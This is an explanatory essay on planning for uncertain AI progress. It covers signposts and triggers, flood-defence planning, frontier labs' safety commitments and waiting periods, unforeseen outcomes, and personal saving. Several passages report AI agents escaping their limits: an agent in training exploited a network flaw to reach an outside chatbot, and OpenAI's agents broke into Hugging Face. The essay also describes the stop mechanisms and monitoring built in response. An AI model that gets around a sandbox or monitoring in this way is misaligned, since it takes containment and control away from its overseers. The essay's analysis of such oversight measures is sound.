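Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that these rankings are only a demonstration. They rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, with no more than two people rating each one. When several scenarios fitted the same description, they picked the more severe, and most of the scenarios suit a world of rapid AI progress better than a slow one. The rankings are based on counts of scenarios, so a different selection could easily change the order. They mention that 12 of 15 scenarios once used for US emergency planning were about terrorism, which similarly skewed the resulting list of capabilities.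 The ratings also leave out the cost of building each capability, so a "no-regret" capability in their sense could still be a poor use of money.

Simulating AI's effects would be harder than simulating a river. The Colorado planners had long records of the river's flow and a model that the Bureau of Reclamation already used to manage its dams. Nobody has comparable records of what happens to jobs when AI can do most office work. Analysts disagree about how the variables affect each other as well as about their values, so they would need to test their plans in several models. The economic model that Korinek and colleagues used for their three AI scenarios could be one of them.

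Building such models takes time and money, but AI can now do some of the work. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to turn ordinary descriptions of two planning problems, lake pollution and a wind-power company's bidding in an electricity market, into simulation programs. Both programs were acceptable after a few rounds of human correction. The electricity problem is better evidence, because the lake problem is a standard test with public code that ChatGPT may have seen in training. In both cases, people already knew what a good answer looked like, whereas a program about AI and employment could run without errors and still contain the wrong relationships.

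A health ministry deciding whether to fund 1,000 more medical school places a year could start with a small model. It could vary the date of AGI from 2028 to never, and let hospitals adopt AI as slowly as factories adopted electric motors or as quickly as offices adopted cloud software. It could also vary how many doctors retire early and whether the law lets AI treat patients without a doctor. The ministry would then look for futures in which many of the new doctors can't find work. If nearly all of those futures combine early AGI, fast adoption and a change in the law, the ministry could fund the places now and include the cost of surplus doctors when it considers changing the law.

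## How can a plan change as evidence arrives?

A health ministry can fund extra medical school places now and reconsider if AI starts treating patients without doctors, but it has to notice in time. By the time unemployed doctors appear in the statistics, six more year groups will already be at medical school. The ministry therefore has to decide early what to measure, which reading should make it review or change the plan, and what the change would be. Planners call the measure a signpost and the reading a trigger.

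### Finding what a plan depends on

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet threat behind most of the army's plans was disappearing. Planners who use it take five steps:

1. They list the plan's assumptions, including those nobody wrote down.
2. They pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change of plan, and vulnerable if something plausible could make it fail during the plan's lifetime.
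3. They choose signposts that would show these assumptions failing.
4. They take shaping actions, which make the assumptions less likely to fail.
5. They take hedging actions, which limit the damage if the assumptions fail anyway.

The ministry's plan assumes that a doctor must approve each treatment, and this assumption is both load-bearing and vulnerable. The plan also assumes that people will still fall ill, which is hardly vulnerable, and it may assume that hospitals will keep their current software supplier, which matters little. A good signpost for the assumption about doctors would be the number of treatments that regulators let AI give without a doctor's approval. As a shaping action, the ministry could ask for a five-year transition in any new law. As a hedge, it could let medical students transfer to other health degrees after their third year.

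The second step is the hardest, because an assumption that everyone in the room shares may never get onto the list.

### London's flood defences

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published in 2013, adds a map of what to do next. For each measure, planners work out the conditions in which it would stop being good enough, which other measures could replace it, and how long those would take to prepare. The map resembles a metro map, with stations where planners can switch from one measure to another. They then choose first steps that keep several later measures available.

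London's flood plan works in much the same way. The Thames Barrier began protecting the city from storm surges in 1982, nearly 30 years after the flood that prompted it. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the government approved in 2012, expects about 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 but includes options for up to 2.7 metres. The planners linked these options to amounts of sea-level rise, so they can bring work forward if the sea rises faster than expected or delay it if the rise is slower.

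Suppose the barrier will be adequate until the sea has risen another 40 centimetres, and replacing it takes 25 years. At 6 millimetres a year, the sea will rise 15 centimetres in that time, so the agency has to commit to a replacement once the sea has risen 25 centimetres. At 12 millimetres a year, it has to commit after a rise of 10 centimetres.

The agency monitors ten indicators and reviews the plan about every ten years. After the first full review, it responded to new evidence by moving the deadline for raising the river walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. Nobody will know for decades whether this approach works better than building a bigger barrier at once.

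A single signpost can still mislead. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than usual, but 41 of those closures were to relieve flooding from rivers swollen by heavy rain. Someone watching only the number of closures might have concluded that the sea was rising alarmingly fast.

### How early a trigger has to be

The sea rises by millimetres a year, so the agency can subtract a safety margin from the danger level. Some AI capabilities have grown by repeated doubling, and planners have to divide instead:

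n = (detection time + response time) ÷ doubling time

trigger = danger level ÷ 2ⁿ

Suppose a capability doubles every six months, detection takes three months and the response takes 18. The planners then need (3 + 18) ÷ 6 = 3.5 doublings of warning. Because 2³·⁵ is about 11, they have to set the trigger at about one eleventh of the danger level.

Three months is a realistic time for detection. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR, with access to internal data, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic.

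Engineers at a power company with old control software might expect serious attacks once AI can do software work on its own that would take a skilled person 1,000 hours. Their trigger would be work that would take that person about 88 hours, or roughly two working weeks. They would have to ask for money while AI still seemed far too weak to threaten the company.

If the doubling time halves to three months, the company needs seven doublings of warning, so the trigger drops to 1/128 of the danger level, or about eight hours. If the company kept the old trigger, AI would reach the danger level 10.5 months after passing that trigger. Detection would take three of those months, and the engineers would finish the upgrade 10.5 months after AI reached the danger level, when it could do more than 11,000 hours of work.

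When the company should start depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. METR measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. From there, AI would reach the company's trigger in about October 2028 if the horizon doubles every six months, but in September 2026 if it doubles every three.

Planners can also change the trigger by working faster or more slowly:

| Case | Detection and response | Doublings needed | Trigger, as a share of the danger level |
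|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 21 months | 3.5 | 1/11 |
| Doubling time halves to three months | 21 months | 7 | 1/128 |
| A six-monthly review adds up to six months' delay | 27 months | 4.5 | 1/23 |
| Planners do half the response beforehand | 12 months | 2 | 1/4 |
| They do half beforehand, and the doubling time halves | 12 months | 4 | 1/16 |

The third case applies to many public bodies. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that they review their AI rules on a fixed cycle, such as quarterly or twice a year. That is much more often than the Thames plan is reviewed, but in this example a doubling still occurs between twice-yearly reviews.

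The calculation assumes that the danger level is known, but the company can only guess it. If the real level is 250 hours instead of 1,000, the danger arrives two doublings earlier, which is a year earlier in the original example.

### False alarms and missed ones

A low trigger gives more warning but also causes more false alarms. Suppose the upgrade costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £100 million. A company that wants the best average result should start once it thinks the chance of the attack is above 10%. Near that threshold, about nine in ten upgrades would turn out unnecessary, and the managers might stop listening to the engineers before an upgrade was needed.

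The company could reduce false alarms by waiting for a second reading before it acts. If that takes another three months, it needs 4 doublings of warning instead of 3.5, so it has to lower the trigger from 1/11 to 1/16 of the danger level. The lower trigger may bring back some of the false alarms the second reading was supposed to prevent.

Two triggers often work better than one. Suppose the first half of the upgrade is cheap design work that takes nine months. Even if the capability doubles every three months, the company can start the design when the capability reaches eight hours and hold off buying equipment until it reaches 62 hours. The company risks little money at the first trigger and can still stop at the second.

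Uncertainty about the speed of AI progress can make any single trigger look arbitrary. According to Lorica, METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If the doubling time was six months before the speed-up, the trigger would have to be 1/14 of the danger level for a speed-up of 1.1, and about 1/1,100 for 2.9. Shortening the response time is more useful than looking for a better trigger, because no single trigger can cover that range and a faster response helps at every speed.

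### What RAND advises governments to watch

Sarma and colleagues recommend different signposts for different policies. Governments should base security measures on what AI can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even if nobody has released it. Governments can wait for observed effects before changing labour policy, but they should prepare beforehand. It takes years of legislation and administration to make room in the budget for higher unemployment benefits, add places on retraining courses and create benefits that workers keep when they change jobs.

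Suppose a government notices a rise in unemployment three months after it begins. If a law already lets the government extend benefits, it might start paying them within two more months. If it first has to pass the law and build a payment system, that might take 30 months, and most of the people who lost their jobs in the first wave would get no help when they needed it.

Even a good process for revising plans may not be enough. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that AI could automate a large share of office work so quickly that comparable new jobs don't appear, in which case retraining would help little.

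They suggest five indicators, each linked to a dispute that divides forecasters or to national security. One is how much companies spend on training runs. The other four changed at very different speeds during 2026:

| What to watch | Status in early 2026, according to RAND | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Well below experts on tests such as FrontierMath | AI had solved 94% of FrontierMath by September |
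| AI's share of AI research | AI speeds up programming, but people direct the research | Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August |
| Economic effects | Not yet visible in national statistics | Growth and employment had barely changed |
| Abilities that matter for national security | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | OpenAI judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems |

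RAND's advice implies that governments should already have tightened their security measures. They have as much reason to prepare large changes in labour policy, but less reason so far to make them.

Sarma and colleagues also give two examples of triggers. Planners who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

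The second trigger may be close, at least at one company. In an estimate published in September, Anthropic put the share of work that Claude leads under human supervision at under 1% for February and 26% for August. If the share kept growing at that rate along a typical S-shaped curve, it would have passed half by about October. But the trend covers only six months, and work that Claude leads isn't necessarily automated. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings.

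Other measures of the same change give very different numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, whereas METR later estimated that models were improving only about twice as fast. A planner who had set a trigger at "five times faster" would have reached it by Anthropic's measure but been well short of it by METR's. The pace of improvement is probably a better signpost than code output, because planners care about how soon dangerous models arrive.

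People can still disagree about whether a precise threshold has been met. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. If Anthropic had committed to act at a factor of two, its decision could have depended on whether it rounded 1.97 up.

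RAND's other trigger, AI completing a project of several weeks "on its own", has similar problems. OpenAI organised 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. It is unclear whether this should count, because the project was mathematics and a large team did it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

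### Should a trigger act automatically?

Sarma and colleagues want concrete triggers for reassessing a plan, but they are wary of tripwires that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams, beaten benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, and spread to consumers very quickly. None of these milestones led to a dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues are cautious because planners can't easily define thresholds beforehand, people argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. They think indicators are mainly useful for organising regular assessments and giving people a shared vocabulary.

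Xavier, by contrast, proposes a framework for public institutions in which certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically lead to stricter limits on access, independent review or suspension. He hasn't tested it.

In RAND's examples, policy may instead have stayed the same because nobody had promised to act when AI reached those milestones. A commitment made in advance could stop people from deciding afterwards that a milestone was never very important.

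OpenAI applied this idea in its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. The company promised not to release a model that reached a "High" threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reached the "Critical" threshold would also need safeguards during development.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest model for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI released the model the same month.

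So the commitment seems to have had some effect, although the break-in might have led to the same pause without it. The commitment also left OpenAI plenty of discretion, because nobody outside the company decides when the remaining risk is small enough. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

OpenAI also began to rewrite its rules just as a model reached the threshold they set, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was adding controls, and the existing rules clearly needed work because they had failed to prevent a break-in. But a company under more commercial pressure could use the same freedom to weaken its rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both promises to halt development and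 procedures for changing the policies as common features.

Automatic triggers make more sense when the signal is clear and the response is easy to undo. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes such a trigger for training runs that are supposed to have no internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job and alerts the security team.

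OpenAI had learned from an incident on 20 September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how an agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for another two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

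OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each researcher to build in a stop button. Output also stops if the central control system fails. This is a small example of preparing a response before it is needed. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the order, and in September deciding took much longer than detecting.

The November document also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. These reviews avoid some arguments about thresholds, because everyone can agree on when a company is about to release a model, but they still need a standard for passing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but describes a full safety case, like those used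 in aviation and nuclear power, as something it is still working towards.

### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for laws on frontier AI, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and a government agency could extend the wait. The wait would apply to every such model, so nobody would first have to agree on what share of AI research is automated, though people could still disagree about which models are "much more capable".

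Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it calls an experiment. Häggström (2026) calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that if Anthropic is six model generations away from losing the ability to stop its AI, the waits would delay that loss by 6 × 14 = 84 days. This assumes no progress happens during each wait, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

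On the same assumption, six 60-day waits would gain about a year. Six 90-day waits would gain about 18 months, roughly enough extra time for the power company to replace its software. With 14-day waits, gaining 18 months would take 39 generations of models.

A short wait can still be useful if the developer uses it to test the new model before relying on it for research. Two weeks may be enough to find an obvious fault, but METR needed 11 weeks to assess how AI was affecting Anthropic's research.

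The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic alone would bear the disadvantage of a longer wait, while a law would apply to its rivals too. Häggström rejects this excuse, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

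Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. During the delay it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This commitment to wait is better designed in one respect, because when training starts depends on progress on safety. But Anthropic hasn't said what would satisfy it, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its word.

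Amodei's broadest promise has the same weakness. He opposes a general pause because he believes developers can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He commits to a response but gives no signpost that would trigger it. He could make the promise testable by listing results that would change his mind, such as a model that evades monitoring in several independent tests.

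Someone also has to judge whether a developer has reached a trigger. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against leaving this to the industry and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. METR (2026) had already found in May that one of Anthropic's assessments of the risks from automated AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

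Both companies have since given outside evaluators access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR, that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. This access helps, but the public may still have to accept the evaluators' conclusions without seeing the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. A government that wanted to use the speed of AI research as a trigger would need the right to see such evidence unredacted.

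## How can anyone prepare for outcomes nobody has listed?

A power company can set a trigger for cyberattacks because its engineers have thought of cyberattacks. The other methods also need a list of outcomes, because a planner can calculate a plan's average result or largest regret only across outcomes somebody has named. For the accounting firm, staged change had a largest regret of 2 across the four futures the partners had written down, but the regret could be any size in a future they hadn't listed.

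Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) point out that nobody can assign a probability to a possibility they have never imagined. A planner can still have good reason to think their list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count a person as aware of a possibility only if they could include it in the decision without more evidence or reflection. By this definition, early industrialists were unaware that their factories could warm the planet, and a house buyer who forgets about interest rates is unaware of them too. In one of their examples, people in 1920s Australia released a moth to eat an invasive cactus. A conservationist who asked only whether the moth would eat the cactus would have missed the possibility of the moth itself becoming a pest. The moth did destroy the cactus, but some other introduced species did harm.

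Surprises can also be good. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, its leaders didn't know that hydropower would contribute less to climate change than burning coal.

### Revising a list when something new turns up

Suppose a hospital is deciding how to read its scans for the next ten years. It lists three outcomes, assuming that no two can happen together: an AI tool works as promised (62.5%), the tool's supplier raises its prices sharply (25%), or a new law requires a radiologist to check every scan (12.5%). Then a technician points out that a software update could make the tool worse at reading images from older scanners. The managers give this a 20% chance, so they have to take a total of 20 percentage points from the other three.

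Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose keeping the probabilities of the old outcomes in the same proportions when a new outcome is added. If the old ratio was 5:2:1 and the new outcome gets 20%, the old outcomes get 50%, 20% and 10%. The rule doesn't determine how much probability to give the new outcome.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule can fail. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests they may be planning your surprise party. That should make an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, even though you had already considered both. Similarly, if updates can make the AI worse, lawmakers may be more likely to require a radiologist, so the hospital should change the old ratio.

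Steele and Stefánsson find it artificial to defend the rule by splitting the change into two steps, first noticing the new possibility and then learning from it, because no separate evidence arrives at the second step. They conclude that the proportions should stay the same only if the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare. They found no general rule for the other cases.

### Adding "none of the above"

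A planner who expects surprises can list a catch-all outcome, "something else", in advance. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be, but they accept a more modest one that stands for whatever the planner suspects is missing. People already use vague categories like this. For example, a cyclist can allow for "some unusual road incident" without picturing swooping magpies.

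Karni and Vierø (2016) also extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. The extended theory assigns a probability to such discoveries and a value to consequences that nobody can describe.

Including a catch-all for unlisted outcomes can reverse a decision. Steele and Stefánsson discuss spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. A policymaker might prefer spraying under every listed outcome and still refuse, because the unlisted outcomes seem likely enough and bad enough to outweigh the listed ones.

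They also propose a consistency test. Your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold once you are aware of more possibilities. If the hospital's managers expect that a fuller list would lower their confidence in the AI from 50% to 40% on average, their confidence should already be 40%. The same reasoning counts against paying to stop a better-informed successor from changing the plan, because the plan would then rest on less information. The managers can use the test to find contradictions in their estimates, but not to choose a starting probability.

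### Could anyone judge the remainder?

The hospital has two plans. Under Plan X, it hands all its scans to one AI supplier and dismisses its radiologists. Under Plan Y, it uses the same AI but keeps six radiologists, who also read a tenth of the scans themselves. The managers haven't thought of the update problem, but they give "something else" a 20% chance.

| Outcome | Probability | Plan X's advantage over Plan Y |
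|---|---|---|
| AI works as promised | 50% | £3 million |
| Supplier raises prices | 20% | −£1 million |
| Law requires a radiologist | 10% | −£5 million |
| Something else | 20% | Unknown |

The first three rows contribute 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = £0.8 million. They have a total probability of 0.8, so Plan X is better by £1 million on average across the listed outcomes. If Plan Y is better by an average of d in the unlisted ones, the overall advantage of Plan X is:

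0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × d

Plan Y is better if d is more than £4 million. This threshold depends heavily on the 20% probability assigned to the unlisted outcomes. If that probability were 10% and Plan X's average advantage in the listed outcomes stayed the same, d would have to exceed £9 million. At 30%, it would have to exceed about £2.3 million.

The managers can find some evidence for the 20% in their old risk registers. If 15 events have cost the hospital more than £1 million since 2016, and three of them weren't on the register for the year they happened, then a fifth of its major shocks were surprises. However, AI did much less of the hospital's work during that period.

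Estimating d is harder. The managers can't describe the event, but they can estimate what it would cost to lose scan reading for any reason:

loss = loss per day × (days to notice + days to recover)

Suppose that under Plan X the hospital would lose £200,000 a day, take five days to notice the problem and need another 25 to recover, for a total loss of £6 million. Under Plan Y, the radiologists could handle urgent cases, which would halve the daily loss to £100,000. They would also notice the problem within a day, and the hospital would recover in another 14. The total loss would be £1.5 million. Plan Y would therefore save £4.5 million, just above the threshold.

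But not every surprise would stop the hospital reading scans. If only half would, and the rest affect both plans equally, d falls to £2.25 million and Plan X becomes the better choice. The managers can reasonably judge that Plan Y copes better with most surprises, but they can't say with confidence whether it is better by £2 million or £5 million.

A catch-all is also easy to abuse, because anyone can defend the plan they prefer by claiming that unknown outcomes favour it. Publishing the threshold makes this harder, because a sceptical board member can then ask what kind of surprise would make Plan Y better by more than £4 million, and how often the hospital has had one.

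### Protections that don't depend on the cause

The hospital can reduce its losses from many kinds of surprise without predicting them. Each protection below works differently and can make some other problem worse.

| Protection | How it works | At the hospital | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | Buy time to deal with any problem | Cash for 30 days of disruption | Inflation reduces its value |
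| Reversibility | Lets people undo a choice after they learn more | A contract the hospital can leave each year | The supplier may be able to leave too |
| Variety | Makes one fault less likely to disable everything | Two AI systems built on different models | There are more systems to secure |
| Loose coupling | Stops a failure in one part from spreading to others | AI can suggest cancelling an appointment, but staff must approve it | Approval delays urgent changes |
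| Noticing and responding | Shortens the disruption | Radiologists check a sample, and staff rehearse an outage | False alarms tire people out |

Using several different systems helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a hospital uses three AI systems, each with a 5% chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. The chance that at least one fails rises from 5% with a single system to 14% with three, so the hospital accepts more small problems to avoid a large one. If all three suppliers use the same underlying model, one fault could disable every system, and the chance of losing all three could be close to 5%.

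The case for loose coupling comes from Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex technology. He argued that some accidents are inevitable because two or more failures interact in ways no designer thought of, such as a fault that starts a fire and silences the fire alarm. A loosely coupled system, such as a university, usually survives these combinations because it has spare time and other ways to get things done. In tightly coupled systems, such as many industrial plants, the failure spreads before anyone understands it.

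### Jackson's case for national resilience

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of RAND applies Perrow's argument to AI agents, which act quickly inside systems that are already complex. Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" and argues that countries should compete on how well they handle them. The American and Chinese AI strategies both include measures to manage risk, but neither treats risk management as a source of national advantage.

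Jackson argues that a country's net gain from AI is the benefits minus the cost of accidents. A country that develops advanced AI first could therefore fall behind a later adopter with slightly lower accident costs. In one hypothetical case, a later adopter whose accident costs are only 5% lower eventually overtakes the leader.

That result depends on accidents costing almost as much as AI earns. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and accidents cost the leader 98. The leader keeps 2 a year, while a follower whose accidents cost 5% less keeps 6.9. If the follower starts five years late, its total gains match the leader's about two years after it starts. But if accidents cost the leader only 10, the leader keeps 90 a year and the follower 90.5, and catching up takes about 900 years. The follower also has to pay for its precautions, which are worth at most 4.9 a year in the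 first case and 0.5 in the second.

Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less when accidents are cheap. Many of the proposed measures are cheap too:

- Firms can cap how many orders an AI agent places per hour, so that a mistake produces 20 unwanted orders instead of thousands.
- Operators of power and water systems can keep a way to run them without AI.
- Data centres can develop ways to shut down one customer's AI without cutting off everyone else.
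- Local officials can check in advance whether they have the legal power to disconnect a data centre in an emergency.
- The public can report misbehaving AI, as Americans report suspected terrorism through "See Something, Say Something".

Most of these measures work even if nobody knows who or what caused the incident. That is a considerable advantage because participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises gave different advice depending on whether they blamed China or an AI agent.

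Firms may still invest too little. A careless supplier can harm a company that secures its own systems, so the company may decide its precautions aren't worth the money. Jackson suggests cooperation between firms, and liability and insurance rules that reward precautions. Insurers may find AI accidents hard to price. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people feared that insurers would stop covering terrorism for the same reason.

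### When to stop, and when resilience fails

Preparing for the unknown has no natural limit. A reserve that covers 30 days of disruption won't cover 60, and one that covers 60 won't cover a year. If the hospital could otherwise earn 4% on its money, holding £6 million in cash costs it £240,000 a year. Plan Y cuts the required reserve to £1.5 million by reducing the daily loss and the recovery time, but the hospital also has to pay for the radiologists.

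The hospital could set a fixed budget for surprises and spend it first on measures that also help with problems it has listed. The radiologists, for instance, would be useful if the law changed. Jackson similarly argues that defences against disease are valuable whether or not anyone uses AI to create a virus. A fixed budget is arbitrary, but it stops the hospital from justifying every expense on the grounds that "something might happen".

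Precautions can also create new dangers. Perrow warned that adding an alarm and a fire suppressor might allow three more unexpected interactions. A city that disconnects a data centre to stop a rogue AI agent might also cut off a hospital's access to its records. Planners can catch some, but not all, of these problems by rehearsing a precaution with the people who depend on the system.

Reserves can't help in outcomes that nobody survives. Jackson sets human extinction aside and says that resilience doesn't replace prevention. Protection against an irreversible disaster has to work before it happens, for example by taking smaller steps and keeping the ability to stop.

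Rapid progress would leave less time to respond to unforeseen outcomes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, including destructive technologies that nobody has anticipated. If damage spreads ten times as fast, people have to notice and respond in a tenth of the time to keep the loss the same.

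### Do unforeseen effects swamp everything else?

The hospital mainly has to consider its own patients, staff and budget. Some donors try to do the most good for everyone, however far away in space or time, and unforeseen effects are a much bigger problem for them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves described their position as "complex cluelessness". They have some reasons to think the unforeseeable effects favour one action and some to think they favour another, with no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. For example, research on controlling AI might prevent a catastrophe, or it might reassure companies enough to build dangerous systems sooner.

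DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues from three premises that such donors have no basis for choosing:

1. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, a donor needs reason to expect its total consequences to be better.
2. If the donor's understanding of those consequences is too coarse, there is no such reason.
3. Everyone's understanding is that coarse, because people are unaware of so many possible effects.

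Honesty and compassion can still guide a donor who has no idea how the distant future will turn out, so the argument doesn't imply that nothing matters.

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) proposes using a range of values instead of a single estimate. In the hospital example, if Plan Y could be anywhere from £10 million better to £10 million worse than Plan X in the unlisted outcomes, Plan X's overall advantage runs from −£1.2 million to £2.8 million. The range includes zero, so the managers can't rank the plans. If they can narrow the unlisted difference to £3 million either way, the advantage runs from £0.2 million to £1.4 million, so Plan X is better throughout the range. DiGiovanni thinks impartial donors can never narrow the range enough.

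DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether unknown good effects outweigh unknown bad ones is different from knowing that they are equal. This is a response to the claim that the two should cancel out because nobody knows which is greater. DiGiovanni's argument seems right. A person who has never seen two suitcases doesn't know which is heavier, but has no reason to think they weigh exactly the same.

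Others argue that people's judgements only need to be slightly better than chance. Forecasters have some skill on near-term questions, but nobody gets feedback on the total effect of an action across all time. The ideas that occur to people may also be a biased sample, for example because they notice the interesting ones first.

Richard Ngo objects that the argument would also apply to everyday decisions, since people never foresee all their effects. DiGiovanni replies that everyday judgement is reliable when people understand how their actions work and have often succeeded in similar situations. This answers the objection for treating a headache, but leaves many other decisions unclear. A hospital planning for AI in 2036 has a limited goal, but doesn't fully understand the technology and has no record of succeeding with anything like it.

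In August 2026 the EA Forum, a website for people interested in effective altruism, held a competition for critiques of the argument. It drew 76 essays, and Elliott Thornley won first prize (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges decided not to award a further prize of up to $50,000, but this is weak evidence that the argument withstood the critiques, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

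A donor who rejects the argument still has to decide which premise is wrong, because this affects where the money should go. Someone who thinks it is acceptable to ignore effects they are clueless about should probably favour causes with near-term benefits. Someone who trusts their best guess about all the consequences has to consider even far-fetched effects. Another donor might save the money until the situation is clearer, but DiGiovanni doubts that this avoids the problem, since saving has unforeseen effects too.

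## How can individuals plan savings, careers and family life?

Households have less freedom to wait than donors do. A donor who can't foresee the effects of a gift can keep the money for another year, but every month a household either saves part of its income or spends it all.

Some people who expect AI to change the world within a few years still pay into pensions and raise their children for a world much like the recent past. They reason that extreme change from AI will leave everyone either rich or dead, so their savings won't matter. They plan instead for a milder change, perhaps about as important as the internet, because that is where personal choices make the most difference.

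### Weighting futures by the difference a choice makes

This argument weights each future by its probability times the difference the choice makes there:

value of a choice = p₁ × d₁ + p₂ × d₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first future, and d₁ is how much better off the choice leaves the person in it.

Suppose a 35-year-old pays £300 a month into a pension that grows at 4.5% a year after fees. An afternoon of paperwork would move the money to a cheaper fund that grows at 5%, which would add about £24,000 by age 67. The saver thinks there is a 45% chance that AI will have made everyone rich by then, a 25% chance that it will have killed everyone, and a 30% chance of a milder future. Switching funds is worth:

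0.45 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.30 × £24,000 = £7,200

Spending an afternoon on a pension is well worth it, even for a saver who thinks the pension will probably never matter. Someone who planned only for the most likely future wouldn't spend the time.

The argument works well here because switching costs almost nothing. Saving, however, leaves people with less to spend today whatever happens later, even if the money turns out to be useless. They therefore can't ignore the extreme futures when deciding how much to save.

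### How much to save if savings may not matter

Take a person who earns 100 now and nothing later, and whose savings earn no interest. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that a 1% rise in spending adds the same satisfaction whether someone is rich or poor. If s is the amount saved and q is the probability that savings will matter, the person wants to maximise:

ln(100 − s) + q × ln(s)

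At the best amount, the last unit saved adds as much expected satisfaction later as it costs now. That gives 1/(100 − s) = q/s, so:

s = 100q/(1 + q)

The person should save 50 if savings are certain to matter, 44 if the chance that they matter, q, is 0.8, and 33 if q is 0.5. Halving the chance that savings matter cuts the best amount by only a third, because someone who saves less will have less to live on if the money is needed, which makes each unit saved worth more.

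A simpler rule is to save in proportion to q, so someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that savings will matter saves half the usual amount. In this example the rule gives 25, a little below the correct amount of 33.

In this example, the person has logarithmic utility and no other income later. The best amount to save therefore stays the same even if shares might rise a thousandfold in an AI boom, a prospect that makes some people want to save more. A high return makes each unit saved worth more, but this is exactly offset because the person will be so rich later that extra money adds little satisfaction.

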